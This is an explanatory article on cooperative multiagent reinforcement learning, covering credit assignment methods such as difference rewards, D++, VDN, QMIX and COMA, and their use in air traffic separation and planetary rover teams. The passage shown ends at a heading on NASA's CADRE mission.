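# Cooperative multiagent learning in robot teams and air traffic control: uses, failures and safety assurance

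## What is cooperative multiagent learning, and what do robot teams and air traffic ask of it?

Cooperative multiagent learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn to act together toward a shared goal. An agent may be a robot, an aircraft, or a control point that regulates traffic. The usual method is multiagent reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, mostly in simulators, with numerical rewards for the results of their actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses "cooperative" only for problems in which all agents share a single reward.

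Researchers have tried cooperative multiagent learning on planetary rovers, search-and-rescue robots and air traffic. The requirements for these uses are very different, largely because a rover can stop and wait when it is in trouble, while an airliner has to keep flying.

Take two robots that search a damaged office building. Each can move in one of four directions or stay where it is, which makes five actions. Whatever its camera and microphone pick up at a given moment is its observation. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what it has observed to what it does next. The team gains a point whenever either robot finds a trapped person and loses a small fraction of a point for every minute that passes. That single score is the team reward, G. If one robot finds three people upstairs while the other finds nobody on the ground floor, both receive the same three points,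 and someone still has to work out what each contributed. (Difference rewards, which compare the team's score with what it would have been without a given robot, are one answer.)

Neither robot sees the whole building, a limitation called partial observability. Memory is valuable here because an empty corridor looks the same before and after a robot has checked the rooms along it. Amato notes that a policy using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one using the whole history, although it may do well where little is hidden.

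### The decision problem in formal terms

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- A set of agents, here the two robots.
- A set of states, with probabilities for the starting state. A state is the full truth about the situation: where both robots are, where the trapped people are, which doors are blocked.
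- A set of actions for each agent. One action from every agent together makes a joint action, **a**.
- Transition probabilities T(s, **a**, s′), the chance that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′. A robot that tries to move forward may slip on rubble and stay put.
- A reward function R(s, **a**), which gives one number for the whole team.
- A set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action has led to a new state. In smoke, a camera may miss a person who is there.
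- A horizon, which is the number of steps until the task ends, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step, all the agents choose their actions simultaneously, each based on its own history of actions and observations. The state changes, each agent receives its own new observation, and the team receives one reward. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. The best joint policy maximizes the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, **a**ₜ) over all steps t. Only the training algorithm uses the rewards. The finished policies do not take them as input, so the robots can work in a real building where no reward is measured.

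The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the team. At every step, two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, while ten such robots have 5^10, or 9,765,625. A central controller can avoid listing them all by choosing an action for one robot after another, which takes 50 evaluations for ten robots. But each choice then depends on the ones before it, and the robots need a working communication link during the mission.

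The number of possible policies is even larger. Suppose the robots can only tell "person" from "no person" and the search lasts three steps. By the formula in Amato's tutorial, each robot then has seven possible observation histories. A policy assigns one of five actions to each history, so each robot has 5⁷, or 78,125, possible policies, and the pair has about 6.1 billion joint policies. A fourth step raises that to roughly 9 × 10²⁰. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which loosely means that the worst-case effort grows doubly exponentially. If every agent could see the full state, the effort would grow only polynomially with the size of the system. Practical methods therefore look for a good joint policy instead of the best one.

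### Training together, acting apart

One could train and run the team as a single controller that receives every observation and issues every action, but that needs fast, reliable communication for the whole mission. Alternatively, each agent could learn alone from its own observations. The most common arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, lies between the two. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' actions and policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

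The idea is older than reinforcement learning for teams. Amato traces it to the planning research that produced the Dec-POMDP and, further back, to work on team decisions in the 1950s. He also notes that it has no formal definition, so the label covers methods that share anything from very little information in training to nearly everything.

More information during training does not always help. Many methods train a critic, a second network that estimates how well the team will do, and use its estimates to evaluate the agents' actions. In a standard test problem, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and they may listen before opening one. A critic that receives only the tiger's true position assigns no value to listening, because listening does not change that position. The agents would learn to open a door without listening first. A critic that receives the agents' histories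 as well as the state avoids this error. Even a sound central critic is not guaranteed to work better than individual critics. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, training with either is equivalent in theory and often similar in practice.

Parameter sharing is a simple form of centralised training. All the agents use one neural network, and each agent's experience updates it. The two robots can still behave differently because they feed different histories into the network. Designers often add the agent's number as an input to encourage specialisation. Sharing suits teams of identical machines best, though researchers have also used it for mixed teams.

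Learning in a team has a difficulty that a lone learner does not face. Consider independent Q-learning, in which each agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of the total future reward from taking action aᵢ after history hᵢ, and corrects it after every step:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α[r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, hᵢ′ is the history one step later, and the maximum runs over the agent's next actions aᵢ′. The reward r depends on what every agent did, but the estimate accounts for only one agent's actions. Early in training, robot B may wander the ground floor, so robot A earns more by going upstairs. Later B learns to go upstairs too, and A's estimate becomes wrong even though the building has not changed. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Enabling Safe and Efficient Separation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe such learners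 as chasing a "constantly moving target".

If B's policy stayed fixed, A would face an ordinary single-agent problem. When both learn at once, independent Q-learning may never converge. Even if its estimates converge, the robots can fail to coordinate. If "A upstairs, B downstairs" and the reverse are equally good, each robot may rate the two floors equally, and both may pick the same one. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, converge under mild assumptions if all agents update at the same time on data from the same episodes. But they converge to a local optimum, a joint policy that small changes cannot improve. Amato knows of no algorithm guaranteed to reach the best joint policy under partial observability.

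### Learning, planning, optimisation and fixed rules

A team can coordinate without learning if it uses a planner, an optimiser or fixed rules. A planner starts from a model of the task, such as the transition probabilities above, and computes what to do before the team acts. Most cooperative learning methods are not given that model and learn only from sampled experience. An optimiser searches for the values that best meet an objective within stated limits, such as ten departure times that minimise total delay without overloading a runway, and solves the problem again when the schedule changes. Fixed rules are written by a human designer, who might specify that the lower-numbered robot goes left at a fork.

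The categories overlap, since planners optimise and a rule-based system can contain a learned component. The distinction still matters for safety because an assessor can read a rule or check an optimiser's constraints, whereas a learned policy consists of network weights and its behaviour depends on how it was trained.

Learning methods scale well, run fast once trained and cope with random, changing conditions, according to *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022), which also lists the certification of neural networks in safety-critical uses as an open gap. Older methods remain competitive. In simulations that Groot and colleagues describe, aircraft climbed or descended through crowded layers of airspace, and most of the learned policies reduced intrusions into other aircraft's protected zones by about as much as a hand-designed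 avoidance algorithm did. On the ground, many rescue deployments still rely on rule-based behaviour and manually tuned heuristics, according to *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026).

### Three layers against collision

Any learned system for air traffic has to fit into the elaborate system that already keeps aircraft apart. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, described that existing system as three layers in an operational concept meant to guide the following decades.

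The first layer prevents problems well ahead of time. It includes designing the airspace, sequencing traffic, and flow management, which ICAO calls demand and capacity balancing. Flow management adjusts departure times, routes or spacing so that traffic does not exceed what a runway or a block of airspace can take. This work starts with seasonal schedules and continues through the day of flight, as weather rules out some options.

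The second layer is separation, which controllers on the ground handle in ordinary controlled airspace. ICAO defines a conflict as a situation in which the separation minima "may be compromised", so a conflict is a prediction, and the aircraft may still be far apart. The controller detects the conflict from current positions and predicted paths, works out a solution, passes it to the pilots and monitors the result. ICAO also requires that it be unambiguous, before this process begins, who is responsible for keeping an aircraft away from each hazard. A team of learned policies in which every aircraft adjusts to every other would need that responsibility to be assigned explicitly.

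Collision avoidance, the last layer, acts when separation has failed. On airliners, on-board equipment warns the crew and recommends a manoeuvre. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains that this layer must be separate because any system of separation can fail, and the backup must not depend on the components that failed. For the same reason, ICAO excludes collision avoidance when calculating how safe separation is. On this view, a developer who wants a learned policy to do a controller's job could not rely on the on-board equipment to offset the policy's errors. The controllers' international federation, IFATCA, also cautioned that system design must respect the differences between the layers.

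Separation minima vary. Under US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, aircraft on radar must usually be either 1,000 feet apart vertically or 3 to 5 nautical miles apart laterally, depending on the control facility and the quality of the radar data, according to the magazine FLYING. Better surveillance can justify closer spacing, as when the FAA (2018) expanded 3-mile operations in one of its en-route radar systems. Turbulence in the wake of large aircraft can require more room. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets 5 miles behind the largest class, and 6 miles for a heavy aircraft following one that is flying low and slow. According to CANSO's *Paving the way for sustainable airspace provision*, delegates at a later ICAO conference called for more consistent use of minima across regions, so a policy trained on one set of distances may not suit another country's airspace.

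Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they would cover a five-mile gap in about 19 seconds. Controllers therefore use predictions to act minutes ahead.

### How robot teams differ

Rovers and rescue robots rarely face anything so fast. A planetary rover moves well below walking pace, and nobody is nearby to be hurt. Radio signals to Mars take minutes, so operators on Earth cannot steer the rover around a rock in real time, but it can stop until they have looked at the pictures. Stopping loses mission time, but damage is the larger danger because nobody can go and repair the rover.

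Rescue robots can usually stop as well, or hover for as long as the battery lasts. Stopping is riskier here, because a trapped person is waiting and a stalled machine may block the only corridor. A robot that moves wrongly may also injure survivors or rescue crews. Communication is poor where the robots are most useful, and Ravanbakhsh and Moradi list delayed messages and partial observability among the conditions that such teams must handle. These conditions make decentralised execution almost necessary.

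Groot and colleagues note that air traffic control is currently centralised, with people on the ground who see and direct the traffic in their sector. Decentralised avoidance becomes more pressing with large numbers of drones, which must detect and avoid other aircraft when they fly autonomously or beyond their operators' sight. An airliner in flight cannot stop as a rover can. It can circle in a holding pattern, but it keeps moving and burning fuel, so any fallback for a failed policy must itself be a safe manoeuvre. An aircraft can simply wait only before departure, which makes flow management a more forgiving place to try learning than separation is.

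Agents also have a strong reason to cooperate in crowded airspace. An aircraft that turns to avoid one conflict takes up more airspace and may cause another, and at high densities this can set off a chain of conflicts. Groot and colleagues therefore propose training agents on a measure of safety for the whole airspace, since an agent that protects only itself has no reason to avoid causing conflicts for others.

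Air traffic also differs from the Dec-POMDP in that the formal model has a fixed set of agents, while aircraft enter and leave a sector all day. Parameter sharing helps because each new aircraft can run a copy of the same policy. However, an ordinary neural network needs an input of constant size, so designers often give it data on only a set number of the closest aircraft. This leaves out any aircraft farther away, even if it is the one closing fastest.

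## How does each agent learn from a result the whole team produced?

A shared team reward can mislead an agent about its own actions. For example, three rovers, A, B and C, are in an area with sites worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and each site counts once no matter how many rovers observe it. A and B go to the first site and C goes to the second, so the team reward G is 16. On the next attempt, B goes to the third site instead, which adds 4 points, but C gets lost on its way to the second, and G falls to 14. A learning rule that uses only G would make B less likely to try the third site again, even though C caused the loss.

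Working out how much each agent contributed to the team reward is called the credit assignment problem. An agent may be rewarded for a poor action because its teammates did well. Such coincidences average out over thousands of attempts, but this takes longer in a large team, where each agent's effect is a smaller part of the total.

A designer could instead reward each rover for whatever it observes itself, which researchers call a local reward. That removes the noise but gives B the wrong incentive, because B would get 10 points at the first site, where A is already doing the job, and only 4 at the third.

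In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999), then at NASA's Ames Research Center, asked a general version of this question: how should a designer reward the individual learners in a large system so that the whole system scores well when each learner maximizes its own reward? Their examples included groups of planetary exploration vehicles and air traffic control. They compared the task with antitrust law, which also changes incentives but has to work with people's existing preferences. A designer of artificial agents can choose the agents' rewards from scratch.

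### The difference reward

The difference reward came out of this work. For agent i, it is:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z stands for what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ for the same situation with agent i's contribution removed. In the starting position, removing either A or B does not change G, because the other still observes the first site, so each has a difference reward of 0. Removing C loses the second site, so C gets 6. If B then moves to the third site and C does not get lost, G rises to 20 and the difference rewards become 10 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. B's reward and G have both risen by 4.

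The match is no accident. Suppose B switches from action a to action a′ while the others carry on as before:

D_B(a′) − D_B(a) = [G(a′, others) − G(others)] − [G(a, others) − G(others)] = G(a′, others) − G(a, others)

The subtracted term describes a world without B, so it doesn't depend on what B did. Any action by which B raises its own difference reward therefore raises G by the same amount. Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé (2017), in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this property factoredness. They call the other advantage learnability, which means that teammates' actions disturb the signal less. On the attempt when C got lost, G fell to 14, but B's difference reward was 14 − 10 = 4, still up from 0. Teammates can still affect an agent's reward, as when A's rose from 0 to 10 because B had stopped duplicating A's work, although A did nothing differently.

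Difference rewards do not divide up the team's score. In the starting position they add up to 6, while G is 16. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with the opposite error, in which three agents produce 14 together but have difference rewards that total 15, and treats the mismatch as a problem when agents learn from these credits. The Shapley value avoids it by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. It would give A and B 5 points each for the first site. But it would also discourage B from making the better move, as this comparison shows:

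| Reward given to B | B at the first site | B at the third site |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 16 | 20 |
| Local reward | 10 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 4 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 |

So a fair division of the score can be a poor incentive.

The cancellation is exact for a single step, or when the designer reruns a whole episode without the agent. It can fail when the designer computes a difference reward at every step and adds the results. Suppose A clears a path in the first step, and B uses it in the second to reach a 10-point site. A receives no reward in the first step because nobody has scored yet, and none in the second because B would still be at the site if A vanished at that moment. Yet without A the team would have scored zero. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) proves that learning from summed difference rewards converges to a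 local optimum, but the proof treats the subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action, which is not true when that action changes later states.

### Finding out what would have happened

Designers still have to compute the score for a situation that never occurred. This can be easy if they know the scoring formula. In a traffic problem, for example, the program counts one car fewer in the lane. If they don't know the formula, they can rerun a simulator once for each agent, as Tumer and Agogino did for air traffic. Castellini and colleagues also propose training a network to predict the team reward. Removing an agent may make no sense, so designers sometimes substitute a default action, such as staying put. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) introduced the "aristocrat utility", which instead subtracts the average score over the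 actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one.

The benefit of difference rewards can depend on the experiment. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) describes a test in which 100 agents spread themselves over six sections of a beach. A section with x agents yields x·e^(−x/6), which is highest when x is six. The best arrangement puts 70 agents in one section and six in each of the others, for a total of 11.04. Local rewards undermine this arrangement because an agent in the crowded section receives almost nothing and could receive about 2.2 by moving. With difference rewards, an agent receives about −0.03 for moving and about −0.0001 for staying, so the 70 have no incentive to leave.

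In experiments by Malialis and colleagues, agents with difference rewards never reached the best total, while a competing method that grouped the beach sections did. Rădulescu and colleagues repeated the test with matching learning settings and found that difference rewards did as well as the best groupings. They also noted that choosing a good grouping requires knowing in advance what the final crowding should look like.

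### When a site needs two rovers

Difference rewards fail when several agents have to act together before the team scores. Suppose a site is worth 12 points but needs two rovers to observe it at once, and rover A waits there alone. The team scores nothing at the site with or without A, so A's difference reward is zero, as it would be in an empty field. A second rover has to arrive by chance while A is there before either can learn that the site is worth visiting. If the site needs six rovers, they may never all be there at once in any practical amount of training.

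Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, present a remedy that adds imaginary partners instead of removing the agent:

D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n extra copies of agent i) − G(z)] / n

With one imaginary copy as a partner, A would complete the pair and receive 12 points. If the site needed three rovers, A would receive nothing with one copy and 12/2 = 6 points with two. This rewards a lone rover for staying near the site, which makes it more likely that a real partner will find it there.

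*Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019) describes how the program chooses between the two rewards. The program first computes the ordinary difference reward, then D++ with enough copies for a full group. If the difference reward is at least as large, the rover receives it. Otherwise, the program adds copies one at a time and stops at the first number that increases the reward.

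Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested this in simulation with 12 robots and 10 sites. Each site needed three observers in one test and six in another. They report that D++ did better than both the team reward and the difference reward. The task is still a hard benchmark. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a version in which the team receives its score only at the end of an episode.

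D++ loses some of the alignment between each agent's reward and the team's score that makes difference rewards attractive. For example, rovers A and B might be waiting at separate sites, each worth 12 points only if two rovers are there. D++ gives each rover 12 points for what it would achieve with an imaginary partner. If B joined A, the team's real score would rise from 0 to 12, but B's reward would stay at 12, so B has no incentive to move.

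Copies are also useless when a site needs different types of robot, since a second camera rover cannot drill. Dixit and colleagues therefore track which types of imagined partner have produced a reward and choose those more often. In their simulations, this did over 40% better than choosing partner types at random, and it kept its advantage with up to 15 types of rover.

### Learning how to split the value

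Many deep learning methods avoid computing an alternative score and learn from experience instead. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest of these, usually abbreviated VDN. It works as follows:

1. Each agent's network takes in its own history and produces a value Qᵢ for every action it could take.
2. The training program adds up the values of the actions the agents actually took, which gives Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.
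3. It compares this sum with the team reward plus the discounted best value of Q_tot at the next step.
4. It adjusts all the networks together to reduce the gap.

After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest value. This works because a sum is largest when every term is largest. The same property means step 3 takes less computation, as Amato explains, because the program can find each agent's best action separately instead of comparing every joint action. However, the individual values do not measure credit. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that Qᵢ by itself does not estimate an expected return.

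VDN assumes that the value of a joint action is the sum of separate contributions. This fails for A and B at the first site, where the second rover adds nothing. *QMIX* (2018) relaxes the assumption by combining the individual values with a mixing network, whose weights may depend on the full state during training but can never be negative. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) writes the condition as ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0, which means that raising one agent's value must never lower the team's. Each agent can then still pick its own best action, so the mixing network is unnecessary after training.

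The remaining assumption is that an agent can rank its actions without knowing what its teammates are doing at that moment. This assumption fails for two rovers at the rim of a crater. If both enter, they can pull each other out and the team earns 6 points. If only one enters, it gets stuck and the team loses 12. Holding position or returning to base earns nothing.

| | B enters | B holds | B returns |
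|---|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | 6 | −12 | −12 |
| **A holds** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **A returns** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Entering is A's best action if B enters and its worst otherwise, so no single ranking of A's actions is always right. Suppose the training data contain all nine combinations equally often. The monotonic function with the smallest total squared error assigns −8.4 to every combination in which anyone enters and 0 to the rest, so the rovers stay out and miss the 6 points. Its total squared error is 259.2, against 288 for the best monotonic fit that ranks entering first. VDN's sum also leads the rovers to stay out, because it assigns about −7.3 to entering together and −3.3 to staying out together.

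The fit also depends on how often the rovers tried each combination of actions. If they had entered together twice as often as they tried each of the other combinations, the best monotonic fit would have ranked entering first. But rovers that have mostly experienced getting stuck will tend to enter less, which makes joint entries rarer in the data.

### Comparing with a baseline

Another family of methods adjusts the policies directly, using a critic. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which applies the idea of the aristocrat utility to a learned critic. The critic estimates the team's return for each action one agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. COMA then takes the estimate for the action the agent took and subtracts the average of all the estimates, weighted by the probability the agent's policy gives each action.

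In the three-site example, suppose A is at the first site and C is at the second. B goes to the first site with probability 0.5, to the third with probability 0.25, and otherwise stays at base. An accurate critic would estimate 16, 20 and 16 for these actions. The weighted average is 17, so B gets a credit of +3 for going to the third site. If C gets lost, the estimates drop to 10, 14 and 10, the average drops to 11, and B's credit is still +3. The average does not depend on the action B picked, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning.

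MAPPO, a multiagent version of the widely used training method PPO, has a simpler baseline. Its shared critic estimates only what the team will usually earn from the current situation, say 17 points. If the team earns 20, all three rovers are credited with +3, including A and C, which did nothing new. If C gets lost and the team earns 14, B gets −3 even though it made a good move. So MAPPO relies on many episodes to separate the agents' contributions.

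This often works well enough. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO was competitive with methods that reuse old experience, such as QMIX, on four sets of cooperative tests: simple moving particles, StarCraft battles, simulated football and the card game Hanabi.

COMA requires much more of its critic, which must accurately estimate the value of actions the agent did not take. Castellini and colleagues point out that such a critic learns from its own changing estimates and must cover a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the original StarCraft tests, COMA did significantly better than other methods that combine policies with critics, though its developers expected large teams to be harder.

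Moghaddasi (2026) checked the credits themselves in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, using a simulator that can replay any moment with a different action under the same random events. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a simulated fire. Moghaddasi trained MAPPO eight times with each of four signals and tested the policies on thirty new fires. The burn score, which measures how long the cells of the map burned, was 26.6% with the team reward, 24.7% with a local reward and 20.9% with difference rewards from one-step replays. COMA-style credit scored 27.0%, no better than the team reward. Half of the COMA-style runs had stopped learning, but a change that prevented this did not improve the score.

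Four of the critics predicted the team's return well, with R² above 0.9, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit Moghaddasi measured by replaying those actions to the end of the episode. The training method rescales the credits, so exaggerating them all by the same factor would do little harm. The replays were too noisy to show whether the critics ranked the actions correctly. However, the critics ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews and aircraft, as they had before any training, which suggests that they had learned little about what each type of agent could do. These results come from one preprint with one simulator, and the difference rewards had the benefit of exact replays. The difference rewards also had the path-clearing problem, since a strip of bare soil earned nothing for stopping the fire at a later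 step.

### Team and difference rewards in a drone search

*Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Valianti, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards more directly. In its simulation, two intruding drones enter a 50-by-50-metre area from opposite sides and fly in straight lines toward points near the middle. Two or four pursuers start at the centre and try to find the intruders and keep them in view for 30 steps. A pursuer detects any intruder within 5 metres. At each step it can stay still or move 1 or 3 metres in one of four directions.

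The team reward at each step was the number of intruders that at least one pursuer detected. For the difference reward, the researchers subtracted the number that the team would have detected without the pursuer in question. Two pursuers following the same intruder therefore both received zero for it. Each pursuer learned independently by Q-learning over 100,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times. These were the average total detections per episode, with standard deviations in brackets:

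| Team | Team reward | Difference reward | Optimiser that knew the intruders' paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pursuers | 30.28 (2.69) | 33.96 (2.27) | 46.67 (0.45) |
| 4 pursuers | 37.55 (1.98) | 44.20 (0.86) | 46.65 (0.44) |

Difference rewards improved the result by about 12% with two pursuers and 18% with four. That fits the idea that teammates' actions add more noise in larger teams, but two team sizes are too few to establish a trend. With four pursuers, the learned policies reached almost 95% of the optimiser's score without knowing where the intruders would go. But the conditions were easy, with perfect detection at short range and intruders that never changed course. Valianti and colleagues planned field tests but had not yet run them.

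### What an aligned reward leaves out

Even a perfectly aligned reward does not guarantee that the team finds the best joint policy, because alignment only concerns what happens when one agent changes its behavior and the others don't. Suppose both rovers are holding position at the crater. If one enters alone, G and its own difference reward both fall by 12 points. Neither rover therefore has an incentive to enter first, even though they could earn 6 points by entering together.

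A more serious problem for safety is that the team reward, G, may omit a hazard, and a difference reward then omits it too. In the drone experiment, G counts intruders in view but subtracts nothing if two pursuers collide. It also gives no credit for a second pursuer that could take over if the first one's sensor failed. All the pursuers even start at the same point, which real drones could not do.

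In the rover example, suppose the route to the third site crosses a slope where B has a one-in-ten chance of getting permanently stuck right after it observes the site. If G counts only observations, B's difference reward for going there is still 4. If G also subtracts 50 points for a lost rover, the expected penalty is 5 and B's expected difference reward becomes −1, so B should stay where it is. The decision depends on the penalty the designer chooses. If losing a rover subtracted 30 points, the expected penalty would be 3 and B's expected difference reward would be 1, so B should still go.

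## How do teams of rovers explore another world, and how much of it is learned?

Much of the research on learning for planetary rovers uses a simple simulation that Adrian Agogino and Kagan Tumer developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 2000s. In CADRE, a NASA lunar mission, a planner coordinates the rovers. According to *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026), CADRE would be the first mission in which NASA operates several rovers beyond Earth as a single autonomous system.

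### The simulated rover problem

In 2004, Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, described a flat, rectangular world with a number of sites, each with its own value. The rovers start together and have to spread out to observe the sites. The team reward is:

G = Σₜ Σⱼ Vⱼ / dⱼ(t)²

Here Vⱼ is the value of site j, and dⱼ(t) is its distance from the closest rover at time step t. Any distance below 5 units counts as 5, so moving closer than that adds nothing. A rover 10 units from a site earns a quarter of what it would earn at 5 units. A second rover at the same site helps only if it is closer than the first.

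Each rover senses its surroundings only as eight numbers, two for each of four quadrants. The first is the sum of the values of the sites in that quadrant, each divided by its squared distance from the rover. The second measures in a similar way how many rovers are nearby. These sums lose a lot of information. For example, a single site worth 4 points at 10 units gives the same reading, 0.04, as four such sites at 20 units, so the rover cannot tell one near site from a distant cluster.

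The policy is a small neural network that turns the eight numbers into a movement. With ten units in its middle layer, it has only about 100 weights. Agogino and Tumer trained these networks by evolution, which makes random changes and keeps what works. Each rover has its own population of ten networks. In the version that Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, used for their later tests, the program repeats four steps for every rover:

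1. It picks the rover's best network with 90% probability, and otherwise a random one.
2. It adds a random number to each of the network's weights.
3. It lets the altered network drive the rover for 15 time steps.
4. It scores the network, returns it to the population and deletes the worst one.

The experiments compared three ways of scoring in step 4: the team reward, the local reward and the difference reward. The difference reward is easy to compute here. For each site, it gives the closest rover the value of its observation minus what the second-closest rover would have earned, and it gives the other rovers nothing. If rover A is 5 units from a site worth 4 points and rover B is 10 units away, A receives 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 and B receives 0. A local reward would give B 0.04 for an observation that added nothing to the team reward.

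### Larger teams, noisy sensors and broken rovers

In the first tests, with ten rovers and fixed sites, difference rewards produced the best results by a wide margin. Rovers trained on local rewards quickly learned to drive toward sites but then stopped improving, and rovers trained on the team reward slowly overtook them.

The 2008 experiments were harder, but difference rewards again did best. Thirty rovers worked in a world of 75 by 75 units that the program never reset. Every 15 steps, each site had a 2.5% chance of disappearing, and new sites appeared elsewhere. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the original sites would remain after the full 3,000 steps, so the rovers couldn't just memorize good locations.

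Agogino and Tumer also varied the team from 5 to 70 rovers, with as many sites as rovers. The advantage of difference rewards grew with team size. With five rovers, local rewards did as well as the team reward because the rovers rarely got in each other's way. Tumer and Agogino report in *Evolving Multi Rover Systems in Dynamic and Noisy Environments* that in large teams, local rewards did worse than moving at random. The rovers using local rewards crowded around a few sites, while those moving at random spread out.

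Sensor noise affected rovers trained with difference rewards more than those trained with the other two rewards, but they still performed much better than the others even when the errors were 80% as large as the readings. Rovers trained with local rewards did slightly better with more noise, apparently because it kept them from learning poor strategies.

In another test, rovers could detect each other only within 4 units, an area of about 1% of the map, so each had to compute its reward from what it could detect. Difference rewards worked almost as well as before, and got worse only when the radius shrank to 2 units. The team reward did much worse than before because the rovers' local estimates of it no longer matched the real score. Oddly, difference rewards did worse with a radius of 10 units than with 5. Agogino and Tumer explain that a shorter range makes the reward less aligned with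 the team's score but also less sensitive to what other rovers do, and that these effects change at different rates.

Rovers also break, but Agogino and Tumer (2005) report in *Distributed Evaluation Functions for Fault Tolerant Multi-Rover Systems* that performance stayed high when up to 60% of the agents had failed because of faults in their actuators, communications or controllers.

The 2008 paper gives its main result as an improvement of up to 400% over the team reward, which is easy to misread. The figure compares how much each method gained over rovers moving at random. Suppose random rovers scored 1,000 points and the team reward raised this to 1,040. A gain four times as large would bring the score to 1,160, which is only about 12% higher in total. (These numbers are made up, but the paper's own plot of final scores for different team sizes runs only from 1,050 to 1,350.)

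The experiments are good evidence about rewards but much weaker evidence about how real rovers would perform. The simulated world has no slopes, rocks or batteries, and a rover can't damage itself. The rovers also learn while they explore, as randomly altered networks control them. On Mars, one bad alteration could send a rover into a crater, so a real team would have to do most of its learning in a simulator before launch.

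### Learned teams since then

Researchers still use harder versions of this problem as benchmarks. In *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (2026), rovers that cannot communicate with each other have several objectives at once, which may concern time, distance travelled or different types of site. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* adds rewards for exploring and weights them by the value of a site. A rover benefits from that weighting only once it is close enough to observe the site, so the weighting does not help it find the site.

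Other work gives the robots different jobs. *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO* (2026) trains mixed teams to divide up tasks and plan their paths. It starts from an earlier prospecting study on Earth, in which legged robots with different skills worked in parallel, but five human operators decided which robot did each task and in what order. Operators on Earth would find it difficult to manage a larger team on Mars this way because of the communication delay.

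Some learned teams have run on real machines, though not on planetary rovers exploring together. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) tested networks evolved with difference rewards on teams of four and eight marine vehicles in a 100 by 60 metre area. Each network proposed a speed and heading, which the vehicle's software combined with the preferences of its other behaviours. In the four-vehicle tests, the difference reward encouraged the vehicles to spread out, and they had no more close encounters than a baseline team.

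*Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) describes a drone that lands on a moving rover. The researchers compared a plain neural network with a policy that combines learning and model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of how the vehicles move. The combined policy landed in all five of its hardware trials, and the plain network landed in three of five. This result is suggestive, but if the two policies were equally reliable and two of the ten landings failed, both failures would be the plain network's about 22% of the time. The paper also reports that other runs looked similar.

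Planning research has gone further in modelling the terrain. *A Novel Methodology for Autonomous Planetary Exploration Using Multi-Robot Teams* (Swinton, Ewers and colleagues, 2024) simulated five small rovers on a scaled-down model of part of Jezero crater on Mars, built from orbital images. The software plans one rover's path, then plans the next rover's path around it, and so on through the team. In more than 942,000 measurements, the rovers exceeded their 15-degree tilt limit only 25 times, when they slipped. The paths also avoided collisions between rovers, assuming that no rover develops a fault. The map of interesting sites was random, so the study is better evidence about driving safely than about finding such sites.

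### How CADRE coordinates its rovers

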